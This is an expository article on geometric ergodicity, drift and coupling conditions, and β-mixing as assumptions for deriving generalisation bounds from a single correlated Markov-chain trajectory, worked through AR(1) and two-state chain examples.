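# Geometric ergodicity of Markov processes as an assumption for learning from correlated samples

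## Why correlated samples need an assumption about dependence

A lot of data in statistics and machine learning arrive as one long record, such as a temperature series, the logged states of a machine or the output of a simulation, in which each observation depends on the one before. The standard theory of learning covers independent observations, so extending its guarantees to such a record requires an assumption about how fast the dependence fades. One such assumption is geometric ergodicity, under which the influence of a random process's starting state on later states decays exponentially, whatever that starting state is.

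### One trajectory, and an error to measure

A Markov chain is a random sequence X_0, X_1, X_2, … whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. Its transition kernel P gives, for each current state x, the distribution P(x,·) of the next state; P^t(x,·) is the distribution t steps ahead. A stationary distribution π is one that the kernel leaves unchanged, so if X_0 has distribution π, every later state does too. The usual way to compare two distributions is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

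The example throughout will be the first-order autoregressive process, AR(1), given by X_{t+1} = aX_t + noise, where a is between −1 and 1 and the noise is independent and normal with variance τ². P(x,·) is the normal distribution with mean ax and variance τ², and the stationary distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance v = τ²/(1−a²). After t steps from x, the state has mean a^t·x and variance v(1−a^{2t}), so the effect of the starting point fades as t grows. After 50 steps, about half a percent of the initial displacement is left in the mean when a = 0.9, compared with about 60 percent when a = 0.99.

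In *Learning ergodic dynamical systems from a finite trajectory*, Kachaiev, Villa and Rosasco (2026) consider a learner that sees a single trajectory and fits a model h to predict X_{t+1} from X_t. The training error R̂(h) is the average loss over the n transitions in the trajectory. The goal is to make R(h) small, where R(h) is the expected loss when X_t is drawn from the stationary distribution π and X_{t+1} from the transition kernel given X_t. They do not assume that the trajectory starts in π, since a learner typically does not know π and cannot sample from it.

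Measuring error under π makes sense when the goal is a low long-run average loss along the continuation of the same trajectory, even though the learner's next prediction starts from a known state. For an ergodic chain (one whose time averages converge to averages under π), that long-run average is R(h). Some authors have instead proposed targeting the expected loss at the next step given everything seen so far. In *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013), Shalizi and Kontorovich prefer the long-run average, because the next-step target changes with every new observation and reaching it would require learning the whole dependence structure of the process.

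We therefore want a generalisation bound, which is a high-probability upper limit on how far the fitted model's error R can exceed its training error R̂.

### The argument for independent data

For independent, identically distributed observations the simplest such bound takes two steps. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with finite hypothesis classes*, gives them for a finite collection H of candidate models, from which the learner picks the one with the smallest training error. Losses lie between 0 and 1. (Squared error does not do this by itself, so one has to cap it or assume bounded data.)

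Start with a single model h that the learner fixed before seeing any data. Its training losses are independent random numbers with mean R(h), and the inequality that Hoeffding proved in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963) controls their average. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( log(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The fitted model is a different matter. The learner chose it because it did well on these very observations, so its training losses depend on each other even though the observations do not. The way round this is to make the inequality hold for every candidate at once. Give each of the |H| models a failure probability of δ/|H|. The probability that at least one of them fails is at most the sum of these, which is δ; this is the union bound. So with probability at least 1 − δ every model in H, the fitted one included, satisfies

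R(h) − R̂(h) ≤ √( log(|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

With 500 candidates, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.021. The bound is useful because it depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm.

The first step uses both assumptions about the data. Identical distribution ensures that the training error of a fixed model has mean R(h). Hoeffding's proof uses independence to bound the expected value of exp(s × the sum of the n deviations) for a positive number s. When the deviations are independent, this expectation is a product of n factors, each at most exp(s²/8), so it is at most exp(ns²/8). If instead every observation is a copy of the first, the same method gives only exp(n²s²/8), and the resulting inequality does not improve as n grows.

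A theory for trajectories has to repair the first step but can keep the union bound, which holds for any events, independent or not.

### What 10,000 correlated observations are worth

A trajectory violates both assumptions. Its observations are not identically distributed unless X_0 has distribution π, because the early ones come from the wrong distribution. If the AR(1) process with a = 0.99 starts ten stationary standard deviations above its mean, the expected value of X_t is 10 × 0.99^t standard deviations above the mean, and the average of the first 10,000 values is still, in expectation, 0.1 standard deviations too high. This bias is large compared with the standard error of 0.01 that independent observations would give, but it shrinks like 1/n, and a learner can reduce it by discarding the early observations.

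The dependence remains even when the chain starts in π. States k steps apart in a stationary AR(1) process have correlation a^k, and summing these correlations gives the variance of the mean of n successive values:

(v/n) · [ 1 + 2 Σ_{k=1}^{n−1} (1 − k/n) a^k ] ≈ (v/n) · (1+a)/(1−a) for large n.

Independent observations would give v/n. Geyer, in *Introduction to MCMC*, a chapter on the simulation method Markov chain Monte Carlo, works through this example and reads the extra factor as a discount on the sample. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same accuracy. (For other chains the actual autocorrelations take the place of a^k, as in the definition in Stan's *Effective sample size*, a manual page for a statistical program.)

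| a | Variance factor (1+a)/(1−a) | Effective size of 10,000 observations | Observations needed for a standard error of 1% of the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3,333 | 30,000 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 526 | 190,000 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 50 | 1,990,000 |

For short records at high correlation, the large-n formula is inaccurate and the full sum is needed. A hundred observations at a = 0.99 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Sampling the same stretch of time more finely does not help. *Intuition for an Old Curiosity and an Implication for MCMC* (Lavine and Hodges, 2021) discusses a result by Morris and Ebey that the sample mean in an AR(1) model becomes less precise as more equally spaced observations are added within a fixed interval.

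Dependence can also help. In the AR(1) example with a = −0.5, successive values tend to fall on opposite sides of the mean, so their errors partly cancel, and 10,000 observations estimate the mean as accurately as 30,000 independent ones. The effective sample size depends on the quantity being averaged as well as on the chain. A learner judges models by their losses, so the effective sample size can differ between models on the same data. With squared error and a = 0.9, the model that always predicts 0 has loss X_{t+1}², whose autocorrelation at lag k is a^{2k}, so 10,000 transitions estimate its expected loss about as accurately as 1,050 independent ones. The model that predicts aX_t has a loss equal to the squared noise, which is independent from step to step, so its effective sample size is the full 10,000.

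The effective sample size cannot simply replace n in the generalisation bound, because it describes only a variance, which is too little for a useful union bound. With 500 candidates, the substitution would change the guarantee from 0.021 to 0.30 at an effective size of 50. But Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a guarantee of 0.5 for the same 500 candidates even with 10,000 independent observations. The guarantee of 0.021 depends on the exponential tail bound in Hoeffding's inequality, and for a trajectory one has to prove such a bound anew.

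The AR(1) factor is known here because a is known. Geyer points out that in real applications nobody knows the asymptotic variance, and one can conclude from the example only that the required sample may be very large, not how large.

### Convergence without a rate

Ergodicity is the weakest assumption one might hope to rely on. By the ergodic theorem, the average of any integrable function along the trajectory converges to its average under π with probability 1. For the loss of a fixed model, this means that R̂(h) converges to R(h), so a learner choosing from a finite class eventually does as well as the best candidate. Sutherland complains that results of this type for independent data give no guarantee at 1,000 observations, or of any improvement between 1,000 and a million, and the same is true here.

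Suppose a chain has two states, 0 and 1, and at each step switches with probability p and otherwise stays put. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the stationary distribution gives each state probability 1/2, and the ergodic theorem applies. But if p is one in a million, then with probability 0.99 the chain never switches during 10,000 observations, and the learner sees only one of the two states. The same failure occurs at any sample size if p is small enough, so no sample size works for all ergodic chains, even if they are restricted to two states.

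Adams and Nobel proved in 2010 that, for every ergodic process, training errors converge to true errors uniformly over certain infinite classes of models. The convergence may be arbitrarily slow, as Shalizi notes in his bibliography *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009, updated 2026). For finite chains, Wolfer and Kontorovich showed in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) that the number of observations needed to learn the transition probabilities from one path necessarily depends on the spectral gap, the distance between the eigenvalue 1 of the transition matrix and the rest of its spectrum. In a two-state chain that switches state with small probability p at each step, the gap is 2p.

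Geometric ergodicity supplies the missing rate at which the influence of the past fades. It requires the total variation distance between P^t(x,·) and π to be at most C(x)ρ^t for some ρ < 1. The two-state chain meets this requirement for every p strictly between 0 and 1, since its distance after t steps is exactly |1−2p|^t/2. But when p is one in a million, the distance takes about 347,000 steps to fall to 1/4. For a learner with 10,000 observations, knowing only that an exponential rate exists is therefore no more useful than knowing that the chain is ergodic. A numerical guarantee needs values for C and ρ, or at least upper bounds on them.

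### From stability theory to learning bounds

Probabilists had results on when a Markov chain converges to its stationary distribution, and how fast, well before learning theorists needed them. Sean Meyn and Richard Tweedie gathered much of this theory in a 1993 monograph, *Markov Chains and Stochastic Stability*, and Kachaiev and colleagues still cite their work for the assumption of geometric ergodicity.

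*A Markovian extension of Valiant's learning model* (Aldous and Vazirani, 1990) replaces the independent examples in Leslie Valiant's model with examples visited by a random walk. The examples are at the vertices of an exponentially large graph, the learner guesses the label at each vertex it reaches, and the measure of success is the expected number of mistakes. Bartlett, Fischer and Höffgen then studied a walk on strings of d bits that changes one randomly chosen bit at a time.

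Surprisingly, correlated examples in that second model can make learning take less computing time. *Separating Models of Learning from Correlated and Uncorrelated Data*, by Elbaz, Lee and colleagues, proves that if one-way functions exist (functions easy to compute and hard to invert, on which cryptography relies), then there is a class of functions that an algorithm can learn in polynomial time from the walk but not from independent examples. Pairs of neighbouring strings reveal information that independent strings almost never do. The paper also shows how a learner can use a known mixing rate. In a variant of the walk that replaces a random bit with a fresh one at each step, d·ln(d/δ) steps refresh every bit with probability at least 1 − δ. With 100 bits and δ = 0.01 that is about 921 steps, so a learner can get a nearly independent sample by keeping one example in 921, though this wastes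 the rest.

Statisticians approached the problem through mixing conditions, which require the distant past and future of a process to be nearly independent but don't require the process to be a Markov chain. *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994) compares the dependent sequence with a sequence of independent blocks and applies the classical theory to the blocks. Its rates cover infinite classes of finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way). According to Shalizi and Kontorovich, Vidyasagar still named the extension of learning theory to dependent processes as a major open problem in 1997.

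*Extension of the PAC Framework to Finite and Countable Markov Chains* (Gamarnik, 1999) extends PAC learning from independent samples to samples from a Markov chain. For a random walk on finitely many states with a uniform stationary distribution, it is enough to multiply the sample size that suffices for independent observations by 1/(1−λ₂) and a logarithmic factor, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. The increase in sample size is therefore explicit and depends on the chain. For chains with countably many states, the paper uses Lyapunov functions, which assign each state a value that tends to fall as the chain moves back towards the centre of its space. These functions are also the main tool for proving that a chain is geometrically ergodic.

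## What geometric ergodicity says and how it is proved for a known model

The standard proof that a Markov chain is geometrically ergodic combines a Lyapunov function, like those in Gamarnik's paper, with a coupling argument, in which two copies of the chain run side by side until they meet. Both parts require a known transition kernel, so the proof establishes a property of the model but not whether the data follow that model. This section defines geometric ergodicity first, because authors use similar names for conditions of quite different strength.

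### The definition

In full, geometric ergodicity requires a number ρ < 1 such that, for π-almost every starting state x, some finite constant C(x) satisfies

‖P^t(x,·) − π‖ ≤ C(x)·ρ^t for every t = 1, 2, 3, …

where ‖·‖ stands for total variation distance.

The definition fixes the rate ρ before x, so one rate must hold for all starting states. It fixes the constant after x but before t, so each starting state has one constant for all times, and that constant may grow without limit as x moves away from the bulk of π. Since total variation distance never exceeds 1, the inequality is trivial until C(x)ρ^t drops below 1, which takes log C(x)/log(1/ρ) steps. With ρ = 0.9 and C(x) = 1,000, that is 66 steps. This delay grows only logarithmically with the constant, whereas a rate close to 1 makes the bound shrink slowly at every step.

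"π-almost every" allows exceptions with probability zero under π. These don't matter if the chain starts from π, but a learner's trajectory may start anywhere. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, give an example credited to Geyer. The states are the positive integers. A chain in state 1 stays there, and a chain in state x ≥ 2 falls to state 1 with probability 1/x² and otherwise climbs to x + 1. The stationary distribution puts all its mass on state 1, so the definition holds trivially. Yet a chain that starts in state 2 climbs forever with probability 1/2, so the distance between its distribution and π never falls below 1/2.

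Uniform ergodicity is the stronger property in which one constant C serves every starting state. Roberts and Rosenthal show that a chain is uniformly ergodic if and only if its worst-case distance, the supremum of ‖P^t(x,·) − π‖ over all starting states x, is below 1/2 for some t. This holds because doubling the worst-case distance gives a quantity whose value at time s + t is at most the product of its values at s and at t, so once that quantity is below 1, it must go to zero exponentially. The mixing time is the first t at which the worst-case distance is at most 1/4, so a chain has a finite mixing time exactly when it is uniformly ergodic.

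### Two chains with exact solutions

Let the two-state chain now switch with unequal probabilities, p from state 0 to state 1 and q back, and write u_t for the probability that it is in state 1 at time t. Then

u_{t+1} = (1 − u_t)·p + u_t·(1 − q) = p + (1 − p − q)·u_t.

The recursion leaves p/(p+q) unchanged, so this is the stationary probability of state 1. Each step multiplies the deviation from it by λ = 1 − p − q, which is the second eigenvalue of the transition matrix (the first is always 1). The distance from π after t steps is exactly |λ|^t·p/(p+q) starting from state 0 and |λ|^t·q/(p+q) starting from state 1.

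If p + q = 1, then λ = 0 and the next state has the same distribution whatever the current state, so the observations are independent. If p + q > 1, then λ is negative and the distribution crosses to the other side of π at each step. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, an example Roberts and Rosenthal use, λ is −0.1. Starting from the worse state, the distance to π is 0.0636 after one step and 0.00636 after two.

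The chain fails to converge only when p = q = 1, where it alternates forever, or p = q = 0, where it never moves. Two general conditions exclude such behaviour. A chain is aperiodic if it does not cycle through disjoint sets in a fixed order, and irreducible if, from any starting point, it can reach every set to which some fixed reference measure gives positive weight. On a finite state space these two conditions imply uniform ergodicity, so geometric and uniform ergodicity differ only on infinite spaces.

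The AR(1) process with normal noise and 0 < |a| < 1 is geometrically ergodic but not uniformly ergodic. For any fixed t, as |x| grows, the mean a^t·x of the t-step distribution moves arbitrarily far from 0 while the variance stays the same, so the distance from π approaches 1. The worst-case distance is therefore 1 at every t, and by the test above the process is not uniformly ergodic.

From each fixed x, however, convergence is exponential. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the t-step distribution from π is ½[a^{2t}x²/v − a^{2t} − log(1 − a^{2t})], where v is the stationary variance, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the divergence. After simplification this gives

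‖P^t(x,·) − π‖ ≤ ½·√( x²/v + a²/(2(1−a²)) )·|a|^t.

So the process is geometrically ergodic with ρ = |a| and a constant that grows roughly in proportion to |x|. When a = 0.9, the actual distance takes about 27 steps to fall to 1/4 if the process starts ten stationary standard deviations from the mean, and about 70 steps if it starts a thousand away. Starting ten times farther out adds about 22 steps. No fixed number of steps is enough for every starting state, so the mixing time is infinite, and a learning bound that depends on it is vacuous for this process.

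Such bounds are common. For instance, Kachaiev and colleagues assume uniform ergodicity, which the AR(1) process with normal noise on the whole real line does not satisfy.

Total variation has another limitation for learners, which is that it controls expectations only of bounded functions. Squared error is unbounded. In the AR(1) process the expected value of X_t² from x differs from its stationary value by a^{2t}(x² − v), and one would like a definition that covers this. V-uniform ergodicity does so. It takes a function V ≥ 1 on the states and requires, for all functions f with |f| ≤ V at once,

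|E[f(X_t) | X_0 = x] − π(f)| ≤ C·V(x)·ρ^t,

where π(f) is the average of f under π. With V(x) = 1 + x² the condition covers squares.

For irreducible and aperiodic chains, V-uniform ergodicity is equivalent to geometric ergodicity if V can be chosen to suit the chain, although it looks like a much stronger condition. Kontoyiannis and Meyn note in *Spectral Theory and Limit Theorems for Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes* that uniform ergodicity is the special case in which V can be bounded.

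### Return times, drift and spectral gaps

V-uniform ergodicity is one of many conditions equivalent to geometric ergodicity. *Equivalences of Geometric Ergodicity of Markov Chains* (Gallegos-Herrada, Ledvinka and Rosenthal, 2022) lists 34 conditions. For irreducible and aperiodic chains with a stationary distribution and a mild technical restriction on the state space, 27 of them are equivalent to geometric ergodicity. The other seven are equivalent to it for reversible chains, which the next part explains.

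Some of the 27 merely weaken the definition. It is enough, for example, to have exponential convergence from each state in some set of positive probability under π, with a rate that may differ from state to state. A single rate for almost every starting state then follows. The more useful conditions make no mention of convergence, and most of these rely on the notion of a small set. A set S is small if there are a number of steps m, a weight ε > 0 and a probability distribution ν such that

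P^m(x,·) ≥ ε·ν(·) for every x in S.

This inequality, called a minorisation condition, means that the distributions after m steps from the different points of S share a common component of weight ε.

The chain is geometrically ergodic if and only if, for some small set S and some κ > 1, the expected value of κ^T is bounded over starting points in S, where T is the time the chain takes to return to S. The probability that a return takes more than n steps must therefore decrease at least exponentially in n.

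Another is the drift condition. It asks for a small set S, a function V ≥ 1 and constants λ < 1 and b such that

PV(x) ≤ λ·V(x) + b·1_S(x),

where PV(x) is the expected value of V at the next state and 1_S is 1 on S and 0 elsewhere. Here V is the Lyapunov function. Outside S its expected value shrinks by the factor λ at every step.

The drift condition is equivalent to the exponential moment bound on return times. If the drift condition holds and the chain starts at x outside S, then V(X_t)/λ^t does not increase on average until the time T when the chain enters S. Since V is at least 1, the expected value of λ^{−T} is at most V(x). Conversely, if return times have the exponential moment above, let V(x) be the expected value of κ raised to the time needed to reach S from x. From a point x outside S, one step shortens the remaining time by one, so PV(x) = V(x)/κ, which is the drift condition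 with λ = 1/κ.

The third family concerns the spectral gap of P as an operator on functions. The gap determines the convergence rate in the two-state chain, and something similar holds in general with the right space of functions.

Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues say they list so many similar conditions because weak ones are easier to establish and strong ones are more useful in a proof. But the equivalences are qualitative. One step in the proof, for instance, takes the set of states whose rate is at most 1 − 1/k and whose constant is at most k, and uses the fact that this set has positive probability for some k. The argument gives no upper bound on k. Someone who passes from one condition to another in this way still knows that convergence is exponential, but may know nothing about the value of the rate.

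### Chains that look different in reverse

A chain is reversible if, in equilibrium, the pair (X_t, X_{t+1}) has the same distribution as (X_{t+1}, X_t). A stationary recording of such a chain has the same distribution whether it is played forwards or backwards. The two-state chain and the AR(1) process with normal noise are both reversible.

For reversible chains, the natural space is L2(π), the functions with finite variance under π. On this space, P is a symmetric operator with a real spectrum, and for AR(1) its eigenvalues are 1, a, a², a³, .... Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2009), in *Geometric Ergodicity and the Spectral Gap of Non-Reversible Markov Chains*, measure the spectral gap as 1 minus the largest absolute value in the spectrum excluding the eigenvalue 1, which gives 1 − |a| for AR(1). A reversible, irreducible and aperiodic chain is geometrically ergodic if and only if it has a spectral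 gap in L2(π). If the gap is g, the correlation between f(X_0) and f(X_t) in equilibrium is at most (1 − g)^t for every f with finite variance.

The gap also bounds the distance from π when the chain starts from a distribution μ. After t steps the distance is at most ½·‖μ − π‖₂·(1 − g)^t, where ‖μ − π‖₂ measures how far the density of μ relative to π differs from 1. The rate is right, but the constant can be very large. A single starting point has no density relative to a normal π, so for the AR(1) process the bound applies only after the first step. If the process starts ten standard deviations from the mean with a = 0.9, half the norm after that step is about 3.4 billion. The bound then takes some 220 steps to fall to 1/4, while the actual distance takes about 27.

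Kontoyiannis and Meyn show that a spectral gap in L2(π) still implies geometric ergodicity when the chain is not reversible. They also prove that the converse is false by showing that there is a geometrically ergodic chain with no spectral gap in L2(π).

Their proof starts from counterexamples by Bradley and Häggström, who constructed geometrically ergodic chains for which the central limit theorem fails for some function G with finite variance. If such a chain had a gap in L2(π), the autocorrelations of G would decay exponentially, and the variance of the sum of n successive values of G, divided by n, would stay bounded. Häggström had shown that for his chain the sums divided by √n do not settle into any bounded range, so the chain cannot have a gap.

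As Gallegos-Herrada and colleagues recall, a geometrically ergodic chain obeys the central limit theorem for every function with a finite moment of order slightly above 2, and for reversible chains finite variance is enough. For a learner, the lack of reversibility therefore affects the theorem only for heavy-tailed losses, since a bounded loss has all its moments. However, a proof that derives a spectral gap in L2(π) from geometric ergodicity does not carry over to non-reversible chains.

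Non-reversible chains arise in ordinary learning problems. The loss of a one-step predictor is a function of the pair (X_t, X_{t+1}), and the sequence of these pairs is itself a Markov chain. It moves from (x, y) to (y, z), and the reverse move, from (y, z) to (x, y), is possible only if x = z. So the chain of pairs is non-reversible even if the original chain is reversible. If the original chain has a gap, the chain of pairs has one too, because averaging over one step turns any function of the pair into a function of the second coordinate alone, and later steps act on that function as the original chain would. But the first step may not reduce the variance, since a function of the first coordinate alone becomes the same function of the second, with the same variance. Some proofs use the fact that every step reduces the variance by a fixed factor, which is true of reversible chains with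 a gap.

To recover an exact correspondence, Kontoyiannis and Meyn suggest replacing L2(π) with the space of functions f for which |f|/V is bounded. An irreducible and aperiodic chain, reversible or not, is geometrically ergodic with Lyapunov function V if and only if P has a spectral gap in this space. The size of the gap is then the exact exponential rate of convergence in the corresponding norm. The drawback is that the space depends on V, so one has to find V first.

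### Coupling two copies of the chain

The standard proof of convergence starts from the fact that, for two random variables X and X′ defined on the same probability space, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most the probability that X ≠ X′. This holds because, for any event A, outcomes in which X = X′ contribute equally to the probability that X lies in A and the probability that X′ does, so the two probabilities can differ by at most the probability that X ≠ X′.

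We now run two copies of the chain, one from x and the other from a random state drawn from π. The second copy has distribution π at all times. If the copies move together once they have met, then ‖P^t(x,·) − π‖ is at most the probability that they have not met by time t. We still have to make them meet quickly without changing how either copy behaves on its own.

A minorisation condition makes this possible. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The Coupling/Minorization/Drift Approach to Markov Chain Convergence Rates*, begin with the case in which the whole state space is small, say with m = 1. At each step, toss a coin that shows heads with probability ε. On heads, draw one state from ν and send both copies there. On tails, move each copy separately according to what is left of its transition distribution, (P(x,·) − εν)/(1 − ε). Averaged over the coin, each copy moves according to P,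 as it should. The copies meet at the first head at the latest, so

‖P^t(x,·) − π‖ ≤ (1 − ε)^t,

and for general m the exponent is t/m, rounded down. The bound is the same for every x, so such a chain is uniformly ergodic.

For the two-state chain, this argument gives the exact convergence rate, |1 − p − q|. The overlap ε between the two rows of the transition matrix is p + q if p + q ≤ 1 and 2 − p − q otherwise, so 1 − ε equals |1 − p − q| in both cases.

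The coupling bound becomes looser with more states. Jiang and colleagues consider a rabbit on a 3 × 3 grid that each minute stays put or hops to an adjacent square, with all options equally likely. If the rabbit starts at the centre, an eigenvalue calculation shows that after 6 steps the probability of being at the centre is within 0.01 of its limit. No square can be reached in one step from all four corners, so the coupling argument has to use two-step transitions. Their common component has weight 9/80, which guarantees a distance of at most 0.01 after 78 steps. Letting ν depend on the pair of squares that the two copies occupy raises the overlap to 1/3 and reduces the number of steps to 24. The figure of 6 overstates the advantage of the eigenvalue method, because the largest eigenvalue below 1 has no effect when the rabbit starts at the centre. That eigenvalue is 0.702, and its powers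 take about 13 steps to fall to 0.01.

On an unbounded space the overlap usually vanishes for distant pairs of states, and here the drift condition comes in. Choose a small set S, for simplicity with m = 1. While both copies are in S, toss the coin as before. While either is outside, let them move independently. The drift condition ensures that they come back to S together often enough. To make this precise one uses a function h ≥ 1 of both positions, typically the average of V over the two copies, whose expected value shrinks by a factor γ < 1 at every step on which the copies are not both in S. Let B ≥ 1 be a bound on how much a failed coin toss can set this back: after a failure, the expected value of h, multiplied by (1 − ε)/γ, is at most B. Then for every whole number j between 1 and t,

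‖P^t(x,·) − π‖ ≤ (1 − ε)^j + γ^t·B^{j−1}·E[h(x, X′_0)].

The first term bounds the probability that the copies have visited S together at least j times and failed to merge each time. The second bounds the probability that they have made fewer than j joint visits. Markov's inequality makes this unlikely, because h would have to remain at least 1 despite the repeated shrinking. If j is a small fixed fraction of t, both terms go to zero exponentially as t grows.

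### The standard proof for AR(1)

For the AR(1) process take V(x) = 1 + x². With noise variance τ², the next state has mean ax and variance τ², so

PV(x) = 1 + a²x² + τ² = a²·V(x) + 1 − a² + τ².

When x is far from zero, the constant terms are negligible and the expected value of V shrinks by a factor of nearly a² per step. For any λ between a² and 1, PV(x) ≤ λV(x) wherever V(x) ≥ (1 − a² + τ²)/(λ − a²). This is the standard form of the drift condition, and S is the interval where V is below this threshold. Any bounded interval is small, because the normal distributions with means ax, for x in the interval, have a common component. These two facts prove geometric ergodicity but don't give a rate, which requires the two-copy bound.

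Measure x in stationary standard deviations, so that v = 1 and τ² = 1 − a². Let S be the interval from −c to c, and let h be the average of V over the two copies. Its expected value after an independent step is a²h + 2(1 − a²). If at least one copy is outside S, then h is at least 1 + c²/2, and the step shrinks h by at least the factor

γ = a² + 4(1 − a²)/(2 + c²),

which is below 1 as soon as c exceeds √2. Inside S the common component is smallest between the two end points, and its weight is

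ε = 2·(1 − Φ(|a|c/τ)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Finally, one can take B = (2 − a² + a²c² − ε)/γ.

At a = 0.5 and c = 2, this gives γ = 0.75, ε ≈ 0.25 and B ≈ 3.3. With the best choice of j, the bound falls tenfold every 42 steps, while the true distance falls tenfold every 3.3 steps. The bound is much looser at a = 0.9. Even with the best choice of c, which is about 1.55, it takes about 111,000 steps to fall tenfold, while the true distance takes 22.

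The bound is weak because the coin toss gives the copies only one step to merge. At a = 0.9, the noise in one step has standard deviation 0.44, while copies at opposite ends of S have next means 2.8 apart, so ε is only 0.0014. Using every seventh state improves the bound a great deal. The sequence X_0, X_7, X_14, … is also an AR(1) process, with coefficient 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, and the same calculation with c = 2 gives a bound that shrinks by a factor of ten every 252 original steps.

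A coupling designed for this process does better still. Give both copies the same noise, so that their difference shrinks by exactly the factor a at each step, and try to merge them only in the last step. This yields

‖P^t(x,·) − π‖ ≤ |a|^t·(|x| + 1)/(τ√(2π)),

with the correct rate and a modest constant. From ten standard deviations out at a = 0.9, the bound reaches 1/4 after 36 steps, against the true 27. Provable constants for one and the same chain can thus range from nearly sharp to useless, depending on how much of its structure the proof uses.

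Often only a generic proof is available, and the bound it gives can be loose. Jiang and colleagues apply the drift argument to a Metropolis algorithm, which samples from a chosen distribution by proposing random moves and accepting or rejecting them. Their algorithm samples from the density proportional to e^{−|x|} and proposes moves of at most 2 in either direction. They prove that 120,000 steps bring it within 0.01 of stationarity from a start at zero, and call this "quite a conservative upper bound". Roberts and Rosenthal cite much smaller bounds for realistic statistical models, in which 140 or 3,415 steps provably suffice, though they concede that the method is hard work.

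### When only the size of the drift is known

Learning theorists often want an example of uniform ergodicity with explicit constants. Kachaiev and colleagues use X_{t+1} = b(X_t) + σ·ξ_t, where the ξ_t are independent standard normal variables and the absolute value of the drift b never exceeds B. (This B is unrelated to the one in the coupling bound.) In one dimension, the density of the next state at y is at least the mean-zero normal density with standard deviation σ evaluated at |y| + B, whatever the present state. The area under this lower bound is 2(1 − Φ(r)), where r = B/σ. The whole line is therefore a small set, and the one-step coupling argument gives C = 1 and 1 − ρ = 2(1 − Φ(r)).

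The quantity 1/(1 − ρ) is, for ρ near 1, the number of steps in which the bound falls by a factor of about 2.7. It grows very fast with r. (The paper's closed-form approximation is about twice as large for big r, so the table uses the exact formula.)

| r (drift bound ÷ noise scale) | Overlap 2(1 − Φ(r)) | 1/(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.0455 | 22 |
| 3 | 0.0027 | 370 |
| 4 | 0.000063 | 15,800 |
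| 5 | 0.00000057 | 1.7 million |

These values depend on the drift only through its bound. If b is constant and equal to B, then X_1, X_2, … are independent draws from one normal distribution. The chain then reaches its stationary distribution in one step from any starting state, but the formula still gives 1.7 million at r = 5.

Measuring the spread of the drift instead of its size fixes this particular case, but in general r alone cannot give a better bound. Let b(x) be B for positive x and −B for negative x. The sign of X_t then changes at each step with probability 1 − Φ(r), so the signs form a symmetric two-state chain whose second eigenvalue is 1 − 2(1 − Φ(r)), which equals the ρ of the overlap argument. At r = 5 this process stays on one side of zero for millions of steps at a time. Independent sampling can satisfy the same bound on the drift, but any constant derived from that bound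 must also hold for this slower-mixing process.

In higher dimensions, the proof does cause part of the pessimism. The lower envelope has to lie below every transition density at once, so in d dimensions 1/(1 − ρ) grows roughly like exp(r√d + r²/2), which is in the tens of thousands for r = 1 and d = 100. The pairwise version of the coupling argument, which helped with the rabbit, compares only two normal distributions at a time. Their centres are at most 2B apart, so their overlap is at least 2(1 − Φ(r)) in any number of dimensions, and 1/(1 − ρ) remains 3.2 for r = 1.

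The AR(1) process can be modified to fit the example. With a = 0.9, the clipped process replaces the drift 0.9x with 0.9c(x), where c(x) is x clipped to within five stationary standard deviations of zero. The new drift is bounded, so the clipped process is uniformly ergodic, unlike the original. If both processes start from the same draw from the original's stationary distribution and are driven by the same noise, their records of 10,000 observations are identical with probability above 99 percent. Roberts and Rosenthal make a similar point with a sampler that is not even geometrically ergodic but becomes uniformly ergodic when they truncate its target distribution at 10^100, although no feasible run could distinguish the two versions.

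For the clipped process, r is 10.3, and the overlap formula gives a value of 1/(1 − ρ) above 10^24. But clipping never increases the distance between two points, so the shared-noise coupling still shows that the mixing time is at most 35 steps. The coupling proof relies on the drift multiplying the distance between any two states by at most 0.9, whereas the overlap formula uses only the drift's largest absolute value.

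## How convergence makes distant samples nearly independent

Geometric ergodicity describes the distribution of a single later state, but the proof of a generalisation bound treats many observations from one path as if they were independent. The β-mixing coefficient measures how far the past and the distant future of a process are from independence. For a Markov chain, it is an average of the distances ‖P^m(x,·) − π‖, which geometric ergodicity bounds.

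### The β-mixing coefficient

Let the past of a stationary process be everything up to time 0, and its future everything from time m onwards. Then β(m) is the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The process is β-mixing if β(m) goes to zero as m grows.

For a general process, this definition involves infinitely many variables on each side, and checking pairs of observations is not enough. Suppose a point moves around a circle of circumference 1 in equal steps, and its starting position and step length are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Any two of its positions are independent, but two successive positions determine the step length and therefore every later position, so β(m) = 1 for every m.

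This cannot happen in a Markov chain. Once X_0 is known, the earlier states carry no further information about the future, and everything after X_m follows the same transition kernel whatever X_0 was. So β(m) is simply the distance between the joint distribution of X_0 and X_m and the distribution of two independent draws from π. Given X_0 = x, the state X_m has distribution P^m(x,·) in the first case and π in the second. The event that best separates the two cases contains, for each x, the values of X_m that P^m(x,·) makes more likely than π does. This gives

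β(m) = ∫ ‖P^m(x,·) − π‖ π(dx),

a formula that Meitz and Saikkonen (2019), in *Subgeometric ergodicity and β-mixing*, credit to Davydov.

For the two-state chain with switching probabilities p and q, the average β(m) is 2pq/(p+q)² · |1−p−q|^m. If p = q = 1, the chain alternates forever and β(m) stays at 1/2. More generally, *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions* (Bradley, 2005) gives the result that β(m) tends to 1 − 1/d for an irreducible stationary chain with period d.

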